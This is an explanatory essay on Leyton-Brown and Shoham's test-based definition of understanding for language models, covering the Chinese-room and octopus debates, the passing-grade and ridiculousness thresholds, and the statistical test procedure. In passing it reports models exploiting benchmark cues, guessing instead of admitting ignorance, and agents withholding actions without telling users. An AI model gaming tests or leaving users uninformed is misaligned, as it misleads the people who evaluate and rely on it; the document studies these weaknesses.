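# Leyton-Brown and Shoham's "Understanding Understanding": a test-based definition of understanding for language models

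## The dispute over whether language models understand, and the paper's answer to it

*Understanding Understanding* (2024), by Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, is a computer science paper about what it means for an agent, human or machine, to understand a subject. They propose that an agent understands a subject if it answers questions about it well on average and almost never gives ridiculous answers. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its answers or whether it is conscious. They wrote with large language models (LLMs) in mind. These are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers had argued for years about whether such systems understand what they write, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham thought the argument had stalled because nobody had clearly defined "understanding".

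### The authors and the paper's history

Leyton-Brown and Shoham list university affiliations on the paper, with the University of British Columbia and Stanford respectively, and both also list AI21 Labs, a company that builds LLMs. Shoham co-founded the company. Leyton-Brown advises it, according to his university home page, *Kevin Leyton-Brown*. They have also written two textbooks together, one on multi-agent systems and one on game theory.

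Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the models of 2024 understood no nontrivial domain, although people in their position might be expected to find that language models understand a great deal. They did have some stake in the remedy they recommended, which was for machines to back their answers with a database lookup or a program. The online bibliographies *Kevin Leyton-Brown* and *Yoav Shoham* both list a 2022 paper on MRKL, a design that joins an LLM to outside databases and conventional reasoning programs.

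Shoham had long been thinking about the question. His list of *Publications* includes an unpublished piece from 2002 called "Searle and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance". On 10 May 2023 he gave an online seminar at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) with the same title as the later paper. The abstract, on Stanford HAI's page *Yoav Shoham* (2023), states his conclusions, that he is "with Turing" and that LLMs as then built are "necessary but not sufficient". He and Leyton-Brown posted *Understanding Understanding* as a preprint on 16 June 2024 and revised it three days later. There seems to be no journal or conference version, since their two bibliographies both include work from 2025 but list only the preprint.

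### The case against understanding

The best-known argument in the dispute dates from 1980, when the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules and no knowledge of Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters, and the rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside believe he understands the language. He doesn't, and he argued that nothing else in the room does either. He concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their shape and so has "only a syntax but no semantics", a phrase quoted in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*.

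Searle grants from the start that the answers could be perfect, so good answers cannot count as evidence against his view. His position is therefore nearly the opposite of one that defines understanding in terms of answers.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to most of what A sends. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and it gets by with vague enthusiasm when A sends plans for a coconut catapult. But when A reports an angry bear and asks how to make a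 weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has learned only which words tend to follow which.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to communicate. The intent concerns something outside language. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from form alone has access only to the expressions, so it has no way of learning the intents.

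The slogan came a year later. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021, and most of it concerns other matters, such as the energy that training consumes and the biases in text scraped from the web. But a short passage draws on the 2020 argument. A language model, on this account, stitches word sequences together according to how probably they combine, with no reference to meaning, and whatever sense readers find in the result they have put there themselves. (The habit of reading a mind into a machine's text has a name, the Eliza effect, after a simple chatbot of the 1960s that fooled people in just this way.)

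The prediction in the octopus story has held up badly. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got no help from it, but any current chatbot will discuss bears and sticks at length. The story's principle, that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning, is harder to refute, but it applies less widely than it used to. William Rapaport, in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), quotes Bender and Koller's definition of a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". Today's leading systems also learn from images and from feedback on the quality of their answers, and Bender and Koller never claimed that a system with that kind of extra evidence could learn no meaning.

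### The case for it

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, replied to the sceptics in 2022 that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He wants anyone who says that a system converses well without understanding to name an observation that would show it. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued from experiments. In 2023 they gave an early version of GPT-4 a wide range of tasks and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed the matter with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Leyton-Brown and Shoham report that the two seemed to agree that LLMs have a measure of understanding, and that they located it in the networks' internal structures.

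Nonzero's essay uses that last idea to reply to Searle. An LLM assigns each word a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of thousands of dimensions. Words with related meanings lie near each other, so "shoe" is close to "boot" and far from "tree". This is a kind of semantics, which Searle's rule book lacked. Searle could answer that these positions only relate words to other words, never to a real apple. The essay responds that newer models also process pictures and can name the apple in front of a phone's camera.

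People who credit LLMs with understanding disagree about what understanding is. Agüera y Arcas and Bubeck's group appeal to what the systems can do, which is an ability-based account. Hinton and the Nonzero essay appeal to what the systems have inside, which is a model-based account. Searle also looks inside but finds no understanding there. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's position is unusual because they accept that understanding is nothing more than ability, yet still think the LLMs of 2024 lacked it.

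Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a 2022 poll that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe most researchers as sceptical to some degree, which is compatible with this result because the poll was about what is possible in principle, not about the models then in use. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that human understanding rests on concepts, meaning compact mental models of what causes what, and that LLMs get their results some other way. They admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, and they call for a science of several distinct modes of understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham responded with a definition, but a single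 one that applies to both people and machines.

The two sides have largely kept their positions since then. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs and intentions. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classifies LLMs as "synthetic media generating machines" and says the claim that anyone has achieved general "natural language understanding" is unsupported. Bender also complains that people who discuss artificial intelligence without a working definition "risk incoherence". Leyton-Brown and Shoham had made nearly the same complaint about the sceptics two years earlier.

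### What the paper makes of the parrot argument

"Understanding Understanding" responds to a whole family of arguments against language models: that they do mere statistics, have syntax without semantics, lack a world model, and lack communicative intent. Some versions add that they have no senses, emotions or consciousness. The "stochastic parrot" argument belongs to this family, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham neither use the phrase nor cite the 2021 article that coined it. The abstract of Shoham's earlier seminar named "Bender et al." among the strong sceptics, probably meaning that four-author article, but by 2024 the citation was to Bender and Koller.

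Leyton-Brown and Shoham share the intuitions behind these arguments, and they agree that there is much that current LLMs "can't be said to understand". But they object to the arguments themselves for two reasons. First, they find them vague. They ask what would count as a satisfactory semantics, and whether a mapping from sentences onto any knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) would be enough. Second, they say the arguments are bare assertions that explain nothing. One person can assert that understanding needs a world model and another can assert that it doesn't, and the discussion ends there.

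This reply is only half fair to Bender and Koller. They do define meaning, and their definition answers the question about knowledge graphs. A graph is another set of symbols, so mapping language onto it would not suffice unless something tied those symbols to the world. Their octopus example is also an argument rather than a bare assertion. It relies on the premise, which many people dispute, that the patterns in even a large body of text carry too little information about the world for anyone to recover what the speakers meant.

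The complaint is justified when it comes to applying Bender and Koller's definition. Suppose an agent answers the bear message sensibly. Under their definition, the agent understood the message if it recovered A's intent, but they give no way to tell whether it did or whether it produced the right words by some other route. An engineer who wanted to know whether a given system understands contract law would find a reason in their article to expect that it doesn't, but no way to check. So Leyton-Brown and Shoham are really asking for a definition that someone could use.

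### Turing, Peirce and the trouble with tests

Leyton-Brown and Shoham modeled their definition on Alan Turing's approach. In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if it passes for the person well enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also use only questions and answers, but they drop the human rival and the deception and score the answers directly.

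That brings their test closer to a variant of the game that Turing mentions in passing, which leaves out the human player. He compared it to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate really understands something or has, in words that Rapaport quotes, "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing thought a few well-chosen questions would expose such a candidate. The sceptics of 2021 also used the image of a parrot, but they thought a machine could in principle keep answering questions fluently without understanding them.

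Leyton-Brown and Shoham also attempt more than Turing did. On Rapaport's reading, Turing did not claim that a machine that passes the imitation game is intelligent. He offered the game as a way for people to reach a judgement, and he dismissed the question of whether the machine "really" thinks. Leyton-Brown and Shoham want to keep that question and answer it. They hold that understanding a subject consists in performing well across it, and they need a theory of what concepts mean to support that claim.

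Leyton-Brown and Shoham take their answer from Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism. In 1878 Peirce wrote that our conception of the practical effects an object might have is "the whole of our conception of the object", so two concepts with the same practical consequences are one concept. On this view, there is no difference between an agent that understands and one that merely answers as if it did. Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that examining an agent's internal state tells us nothing useful beyond what its answers have shown. By that standard Searle's room understands Chinese, at least if the questions it receives cover the language well enough, and so would a giant table of stored answers, which many philosophers would treat as a reason to reject the standard.

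Peirce's maxim supports defining understanding by its effects, but limiting those effects to answers is the authors' own decision. The maxim covers any effects that might conceivably have practical bearings, and answers to questions are only one kind. The authors acknowledge that a dog can show it understands a command by obeying it, and that a friend can show they understand your grief by a kind look. The paper focuses on question answering because the dispute about LLMs is mostly about that. A pragmatist could also find a practical use for looking inside a system, for instance to predict how it will behave when circumstances change.

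The opposing case came from Stanford colleagues. Christopher Potts and five co-authors wrote a section on the philosophy of understanding for a large 2021 report on foundation models, the class of systems to which LLMs belong. As Leyton-Brown and Shoham summarise it, the section distinguishes three positions. Internalists inspect a system's workings and compare them with some notion of what understanding requires. Referentialists ask whether items in the system map onto concepts defined outside it. Pragmatists go by performance, and Potts and colleagues object that performance is poor evidence: tests are fallible, and developers can manipulate them or fit a system too closely to them. They found the other two positions more definitive. (They were not sceptics about machines. Their tentative conclusion was that doubts about future models were premature.)

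Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case that supports their view of tests. One benchmark gives a short argument and two statements, and the task is to pick the statement consistent with the argument. For example, the argument might be that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the items to remove this clue, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of random guessing.

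Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree that the benchmarks Potts and colleagues criticise are the wrong ones, but say that better criteria are available. They criticise internalism and referentialism in turn, saying that these views capture "valid intuitions" but are too ill-defined to apply rigorously.

I think the BERT case helps Leyton-Brown and Shoham more than it hurts them. The researchers exposed the model's weakness by asking it different questions, without examining its internals. Under a definition that covers every question in a subject, including natural rephrasings, BERT would have failed from the outset, however well it did on one fixed list. Mitchell and Krakauer have a deeper worry, that at the scale of modern LLMs any assessment may contain statistical clues that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. To a consistent pragmatist, that worry is meaningful only if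 the clues fail on some question in the subject that the examiners have not yet asked.

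## What counts as understanding under the definition

A definition that covers every question in a subject needs a way to specify which questions those are. Leyton-Brown and Shoham begin by observing that a claim about understanding always has a subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism, or human emotions, even if the speaker leaves it unstated. They call this subject the scope of understanding, or scope, and represent it by a set of questions.

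The name of a subject doesn't determine the set of questions. Most people would judge a tenth-grader's and a Fields Medal-winning mathematician's grasp of arithmetic by different standards. So the tester has to supply the questions or a process that generates them. One of the paper's examples generates an infinite set of questions with a one-line rule: draw two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four arithmetic operations. Nobody has such a rule for contract law. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that real subjects have fuzzy boundaries, but they take the scope as given.

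Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition concerns understanding of a scope, such as world history, rather than of the questions asked about it. A person who can't answer any question about the Second World War doesn't understand world history, however well they follow the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this example to answer a possible objection, that a person can understand a question perfectly well and still be unable to answer it.

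### The domain and the two thresholds

Definition 3.1 says that a domain is a tuple (*Q*, Δ, *A*, *S*), where

- *Q* is the set of questions;
- Δ is a probability distribution over *Q*, giving the chance that the tester draws each question;
- *A* is the set of possible answers, which always includes "I don't know";
- *S* is the scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

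In the definition, a "ridiculous" answer is one that scores exactly 0, so how silly an answer sounds matters only if it affects the score.

The questions needn't be equally likely, so a tester can give more weight to those that are common, important or difficult. If a question is in the scope, its natural rephrasings should be too, so that an agent can't pass by memorizing the answers to one set of wordings.

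Definition 3.2 adds an understanding criterion, a pair of numbers (PG, RID). PG, the passing grade, is the average score the agent must reach, for example 0.7. RID, the ridiculousness threshold, is the highest probability of a ridiculous answer that the tester will tolerate, and it should be close to negligible.

The passing grade is a matter of choice, as it is in a school. For RID, Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer a way to calculate a value. Suppose the tester wants an agent to get through *n* questions without a single ridiculous answer, with probability at least 1 − δ. If each answer independently has probability RID of being ridiculous, the chance that none of them is ridiculous is (1 − RID)ⁿ. The requirement is therefore

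(1 − RID)ⁿ ≥ 1 − δ,

and the largest RID that satisfies it is

RID = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*n*).

For 100 questions and 95% probability, this is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.00051 (the paper prints 0.00052). That is one ridiculous answer in roughly 1,950. For 1,000 questions the limit is ten times stricter. The round figure of 0.001 that they mention elsewhere corresponds to a run of only about 51 questions. (These are the lengths over which the agent should stay clean. Checking that an agent really meets the limit takes far more questions.)

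The definition sets RID, the limit on ridiculous answers, above 0 because no finite test could distinguish an agent that never gives them from one that gives them extremely rarely, so a tester could never become confident that anyone had passed. A limit of 0 would also clash with how people judge each other, since a person who performs well can have an odd lapse and still count as understanding. The LLMs that gave ridiculous answers did so often enough to exceed the looser limit anyway.

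But the second reason depends on whether competent people give absurd answers less often than the limit of 0.00051. Someone who misreads one question in 500 and answers it absurdly has a rate of 0.002, about four times the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give no figure for how often competent people do this.

### The two conditions

Definition 3.3 treats the agent as a function, *ans*, that assigns an answer to each question. The agent understands the scope if and only if both of these hold for a question *q* drawn at random from Δ:

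E[*S*(*q*, *ans*(*q*))] ≥ PG

P[*S*(*q*, *ans*(*q*)) = 0] ≤ RID

The first line requires the average score over the scope, weighted by how likely each question is, to reach the passing grade. The second requires the chance of a ridiculous answer not to exceed the ridiculousness threshold.

Suppose PG = 0.7 and RID = 0.00051. Agent A scores 1 on 80% of the questions and answers "I don't know" to the rest, which the tester scores at 0.3. Its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and it never gives a ridiculous answer, so it passes. Agent B scores 1 on 98% of the questions and 0 on the other 2%. Its average is 0.98, but it fails because its 2% rate of ridiculous answers is about forty times the limit.

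B would easily outscore A on an ordinary exam. The argument for preferring A is that someone who relies on B gets an absurd answer to about one question in fifty, and nothing in B's answers shows which one it is.

To extend the definition to agents that answer partly at random, as LLMs usually do, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest letting *S* return the expected score over the possible answers. They say that their results carry over directly. This works for the average score but breaks the second condition, on ridiculous answers. A model that answers every question perfectly 90% of the time and ridiculously the other 10% has an expected score of 0.9 on each question. Since that score is never 0, the model is never ridiculous under the definition as written. An easy fix is to take the probability in the second condition over the random choice of both question and answer.

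### Admitting ignorance

The scoring function treats "I don't know" like any other answer. "I don't know" gets a very low score for 1 + 1, perhaps 0, which would make it a ridiculous answer. It got a high score in 2024 for the question of whether P = NP (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check), because nobody knew. A tester could even build a scope entirely from facts the agent can't know, such as events after its training data end, to test whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. But a scope where "I don't know" scores well on most questions will rarely be interesting.

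Leyton-Brown and Shoham count the inability to say "I don't know" among the main shortcomings of LLMs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests encourage this. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A guess might be right, so a model that always guesses, however unsure it is, will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four others that dominate the leaderboards for the same reason.

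The ridiculousness threshold can reverse this incentive. Suppose Agent A starts guessing on the 20% of questions it is unsure about, and half its guesses are right and half are ridiculous. Under right-or-wrong marking, its score rises from 80% to 90%. Under the definition, its average also rises, to 0.90, but it fails because 10% of its answers are now ridiculous. To pass with guesses this unreliable, it could guess on only about one question in a thousand.

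The scoring discourages guessing only if bad guesses score 0. If the tester gives 0.4 for a sensible wrong answer and 0.3 for "I don't know", a sensible guess raises the average and carries no risk. The tester chooses both scores, so the definition doesn't guarantee that admitting ignorance scores higher than guessing.

Other researchers instead discourage guessing by scoring an abstention higher than an error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error, and stating *t* in the question. A model then scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with +1 for a correct answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one.

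A tester who uses one of these schemes as the scoring function needs to set the passing grade well above the credit for "I don't know". Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the I-CALM scores are 1 for a correct answer, 0.7 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If the passing grade were 0.7, an agent that said "I don't know" to every question would count as understanding any subject, because it would average 0.7 and give no ridiculous answers. The tester can keep the credit for "I don't know" low, since the ridiculousness threshold already penalizes wild guesses.

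AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has no passing grade. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model abstains. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, because nearly all the models they tested were wrong more often than right. (Models have since improved, and the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, scores 54 out of 100.) Under the scoring used for Agent A, a model that always abstained would average 0.3 and fail.

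Frequent abstention isn't evidence that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions, using a stated threshold rule of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding one line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and above, all four would still have scored better by never answering.

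If each abstention scores 0.3, a model that abstains on 91% of questions can average at most 0.36, so it fails. If the same model abstained on 20%, it could average up to 0.86. A single line in the prompt can therefore determine whether the model passes by changing how often it abstains, which is a reason for the scope to specify the instructions given with the questions.

### Where wrong ends and ridiculous begins

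If the tester scores every answer either 1 for right or 0 for wrong, every wrong answer counts as ridiculous, and the agent must be right on about 99.95% of the questions. Any agent that does this also exceeds a passing grade of 0.7, so the first condition has no effect. Giving 0.3 for "I don't know" makes the first condition matter, because the agent can then abstain on hard questions but must still get about 57% of all questions right. It can still get no more than one question in about 1,950 wrong.

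To avoid this, the tester needs to score some wrong answers above 0. In one question Jackson and colleagues use, the correct heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. They mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A tester applying the definition might give 0.1 for 28.0, which is about 13% too high, and 0 for 3,000. But the definition doesn't specify where between those two answers the score should drop to 0.

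Where the tester draws the line between ridiculous and acceptable answers can matter more than anything else about the scores. If the tester decides that Agent B's bad answers deserve 0.05 instead of 0, B's average rises only from 0.98 to 0.981, but B goes from failing the definition to meeting it. An ordinary average is much less sensitive to such changes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents sometimes rightly held back from an action but didn't tell the user. Giving these cases half credit instead of none barely changed the ranking of 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order). Under the definition, the same change would turn all of those cases from ridiculous to acceptable.

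School marking schemes differ in which answers they score as 0. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares several of them on multiple-choice questions. Under ordinary marking, a model gets 0 if its first choice is wrong. Under a second scheme, it can keep trying until it is right. On a question with four options, it then gets two-thirds of a point for succeeding on the second try, and 0 only if it finds the right option last. Under a third scheme, the model crosses out options it thinks are wrong, and gets 0 if it crosses out the right one. "Ridiculous" would mean something different under each scheme. Across 31 models, the second and third schemes also changed the rankings more than rewording the instructions did, although penalising wrong answers left them much the same.

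Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that they set the threshold at 0 for simplicity and that a tester could instead treat every score below, say, 0.01 as ridiculous. That changes the threshold but doesn't help a tester decide which answers fall below it. The research on guessing doesn't help much either, since Kalai and colleagues say that their framework doesn't distinguish between large and small errors. They later point out that how serious an error is depends on the use, and that overestimating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A tester can build this into the scoring function, but then whether an agent understands elevators will depend on who is testing it and why.

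Leyton-Brown and Shoham also say that the tester needn't list the ridiculous answers in advance. A full list would be infeasible, and developers might fit their systems to it, so testers can add cases as they turn up. Leyton-Brown and Shoham think this is fair to a developer who claims that a system understands. But a judge who decides what is ridiculous after seeing the answers can reach either verdict. It would help if the judges didn't know whose answers they were reading.

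In any scope of fewer than about 1,950 equally likely questions, a single ridiculous answer means failure, which is the strict rule Leyton-Brown and Shoham wanted to avoid. They accept that most LLMs of 2024 met the definition for naming the capitals of countries. But if the scope is 195 equally likely capital-city questions, one ridiculous answer has a probability of 1/195, or about 0.005, which is ten times the limit. Paris would be a ridiculous answer for Australia, while Sydney might be merely wrong.

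Rephrasings make the definition less strict in a sensible way. If the capital question for each of the 195 countries comes in twenty equally likely wordings, a single absurd answer, to one wording of one question, has a probability of 1/3,900, and the agent passes. An agent with a fixed absurd belief about even one country gives the absurd answer in all twenty wordings, and it still fails.

### Questions too obvious to ask

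The definition assumes that the scope includes the right questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham raise a worry, which they credit to Moises Goldszmidt, that much common-sense knowledge is so obvious to people that someone writing questions about a subject wouldn't think to include it. An AI system might then answer the sophisticated questions well even though it would fail the obvious ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham aren't sure how serious this is, because a system without the background knowledge would arguably fail some of the sophisticated questions eventually, but they say it is something to watch out for.

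Their reply assumes that answering the sophisticated questions requires the obvious knowledge. That is a fair assumption about people, who mostly learn the easy things first, but it is less safe for LLMs. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3. Two other systems did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. One likely reason is that these models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling questions unusually hard for them but hardly affects anything else. An examiner in English literature would have no reason to ask about counting letters, and the rest of the exam might never reveal the gap.

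DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably, so this gap was fixable once people knew about it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham leave the more general case to further research. In that case, talking to the agent turns up relevant questions that nobody had anticipated, and the tester enlarges the scope to include them.

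## How the test works with sampled questions and explanations

A tester could check whether an agent meets the definition by asking every question in the scope, but most scopes are far too large. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore draw questions at random and infer from the answers how the agent would do on the rest. Estimating the average score this way takes few questions, but checking for ridiculous answers takes thousands, so they propose using explanations to reduce the number needed.

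### From a sample to a verdict

In Procedure 4.1, the tester begins by choosing the number of questions, *n*, and the largest acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, δ, which is 0.05 in the paper's examples. The tester then

1. draws *n* questions independently from the scope and scores the agent's answers;
2. computes the average score, *ŝ*, and the share of answers that scored 0, *r̂*;
3. calculates a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* for the true value behind each figure;
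4. compares these bounds with the passing grade (PG) and the ridiculousness threshold (RID).

The verdict is

- "understands" if *L*(*ŝ*, *n*, δ) ≥ PG and *U*(*r̂*, *n*, δ) ≤ RID;
- "does not understand" if *U*(*ŝ*, *n*, δ/2) < PG or *L*(*r̂*, *n*, δ/2) > RID;
- nothing at all in any other case.

An agent passes only if its answers meet both conditions under a pessimistic reading, and it fails only if they miss at least one even under an optimistic reading.

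The bounds come from the Chernoff inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. They use the function

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)),

which is 0 when *x* and *y* are equal and grows as they move apart. *U*(*x*, *n*, δ) is the largest *y*, and *L*(*x*, *n*, δ) the smallest, for which *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ln(1/δ)/*n*. A computer has to find these values by trial in most cases, but there is a simple formula for an agent that has given no ridiculous answers: *U* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*). For 1,000 questions this is about 0.003. An agent that gave ridiculous answers more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 without one.

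### What the guarantee covers

According to Theorem 1, a verdict from this procedure is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the size of the scope or the weighting of the questions.

Only the negative verdict splits δ in two. An agent that really does understand will fail if it is unlucky on either the average score or the ridiculous answers. These two risks add up, so each gets half of δ. An agent that doesn't understand breaks at least one of the two conditions, and it can't pass without getting through the test of that condition, which has a probability of at most δ. Having to pass the other test as well can only make a wrong pass less likely. (Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proof instead limits the chance that both tests err at once. That isn't quite enough, since one error can produce a wrong pass, but the theorem is still true.)

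The 5% is an error rate over many tests, not the chance that a particular verdict is wrong. If a tester examined 1,000 agents that didn't understand the subject, the tester could expect up to 50 to pass, and all of those passes would be mistakes.

The guarantee also assumes that the tester fixed *n* beforehand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that an inconclusive result calls for a larger *n* or a larger δ, but a tester who adds questions and tests again gives an agent that should fail another chance to pass. Suppose an agent's rate of ridiculous answers is just over the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing on one sample. If the tester keeps discarding the sample and drawing a fresh one, the agent is more likely than not to have passed by the fourteenth attempt. Keeping the old answers and adding to them also raises the risk, but much more slowly.

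Hsu and Shekhar (2026) warn about this problem in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold for every *n* at once, so the tester can stop whenever the answer is clear. A simpler correction is to plan two tests in advance and give each half of δ. An agent that gives no ridiculous answers would then need about 7,100 questions to pass the first test, up from about 5,800 with only one planned test.

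### How many questions it takes

The table gives the bounds for δ = 0.05. The last column is for an agent that has given no ridiculous answers.

| Questions | Average of 0.9 certifies a PG up to | Average of 0.9 fails a PG above | Upper bound on ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.0003 |

Testing the average takes few questions. If the passing grade is 0.7, an agent that averages 0.9 needs 26 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 as a rule of thumb, which would be enough to tell whether an agent passes even when its average is much closer to the passing grade.

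Testing for ridiculous answers takes more questions because the limit is so low. With RID at 0.00052, the value the paper prints, an agent that gives no ridiculous answers can be certified after about 5,800 questions, so 1,000 are too few and 10,000 are more than enough. If the agent gives three ridiculous answers in 10,000, the tester can't conclude anything, because the observed rate of 0.0003 is below the limit but the upper bound on the true rate is 0.00094. If it gave no more ridiculous answers, it would pass after about 18,000 questions.

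An agent passes a test of 10,000 questions only if it gives no ridiculous answers. It fails if it gives 13 or more, and the result is inconclusive if it gives 1 to 12. Even an agent that averages one ridiculous answer in 10,000 questions, which is well within the limit, has only a 37% chance of passing. Its chance rises to about 70% on a test of 11,100 questions, which allows one ridiculous answer.

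Failing a bad agent is much quicker, because two ridiculous answers in 100 questions are enough. Agent B from the earlier example, which answers 2% of questions ridiculously, has about a 60% chance of giving at least two.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that human judgement costs $5 to $50 per answer. At $10, judging 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the questions change or the developer retrains the model. They call this prohibitive. The judges also have to be extremely accurate. If they give a 0 to one sound answer in 1,000, a flawless agent will appear to have a rate of 0.001, about twice the limit.

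The Hoeffding inequality is better known and has a simple formula, but it would give far worse numbers. Its margin of error depends only on *n* and δ, so it is as wide for an agent that gives no ridiculous answers as for one that gives them half the time. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many questions. When the observed rate is close to 0, the Chernoff bound's margin shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same improvement takes only about ten times as many.

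Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that Hoeffding's inequality would require over ten million questions to certify RID = 0.00052. They give the margin as √(ln(1/δ)/*n*), but the standard inequality has 2*n* in the denominator, as does the related bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). With 2*n*, the number is about 5.5 million, still nearly a thousand times what the Chernoff bound requires.

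### Using explanations to shorten the test

Teachers can't ask thousands of questions either, so they ask students to explain their answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take this idea from education theory, especially from Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe's *Understanding by Design*, which has a chapter also called "Understanding Understanding". Wiggins and McTighe want teachers to distinguish understanding from the ability to "know the right answer when prompted". The *UbD White Paper* (2024), which summarizes their approach, lists explaining and applying among six signs of understanding and emphasizes whether students can transfer what they learned to new situations.

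The paper defines an explanation as an unambiguous procedure that produced the answer and also applies to other questions. It could be a computer program, an equation or a lookup in a definitive table. If someone asks whether John works for Acme, a good explanation is that the agent checked Acme's employee database, since the same check would answer the question about anyone else. Text that merely sounds like an explanation doesn't count, and the paper's appendix has a ChatGPT transcript with many examples of such text.

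Suppose an explanation α covers a share *p* of the scope, and the tester knows which questions it covers and what score *s*_α it earns on them. Let *r*_α be 1 if its answers are ridiculous and 0 otherwise. That share of the scope is then settled, and the tester samples only from the rest. Under Procedure 5.1, the agent passes if

*p* · *s*_α + (1 − *p*) · *L*(*ŝ*, *n*, δ) ≥ PG

*p* · *r*_α + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*r̂*, *n*, δ) ≤ RID,

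where *ŝ*, *r̂* and *n* now refer only to questions that the explanation doesn't cover. With several explanations, the tester adds up their contributions. (Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume for simplicity that no question falls under two of them.) Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee as Theorem 1.

The conditions for failing an agent work the same way, but one of them contains a misprint. For ridiculous answers, the paper has *s*_α where it needs *r*_α, both in the procedure and in the proof. The condition should be

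*p* · *r*_α + (1 − *p*) · *L*(*r̂*, *n*, δ/2) > RID.

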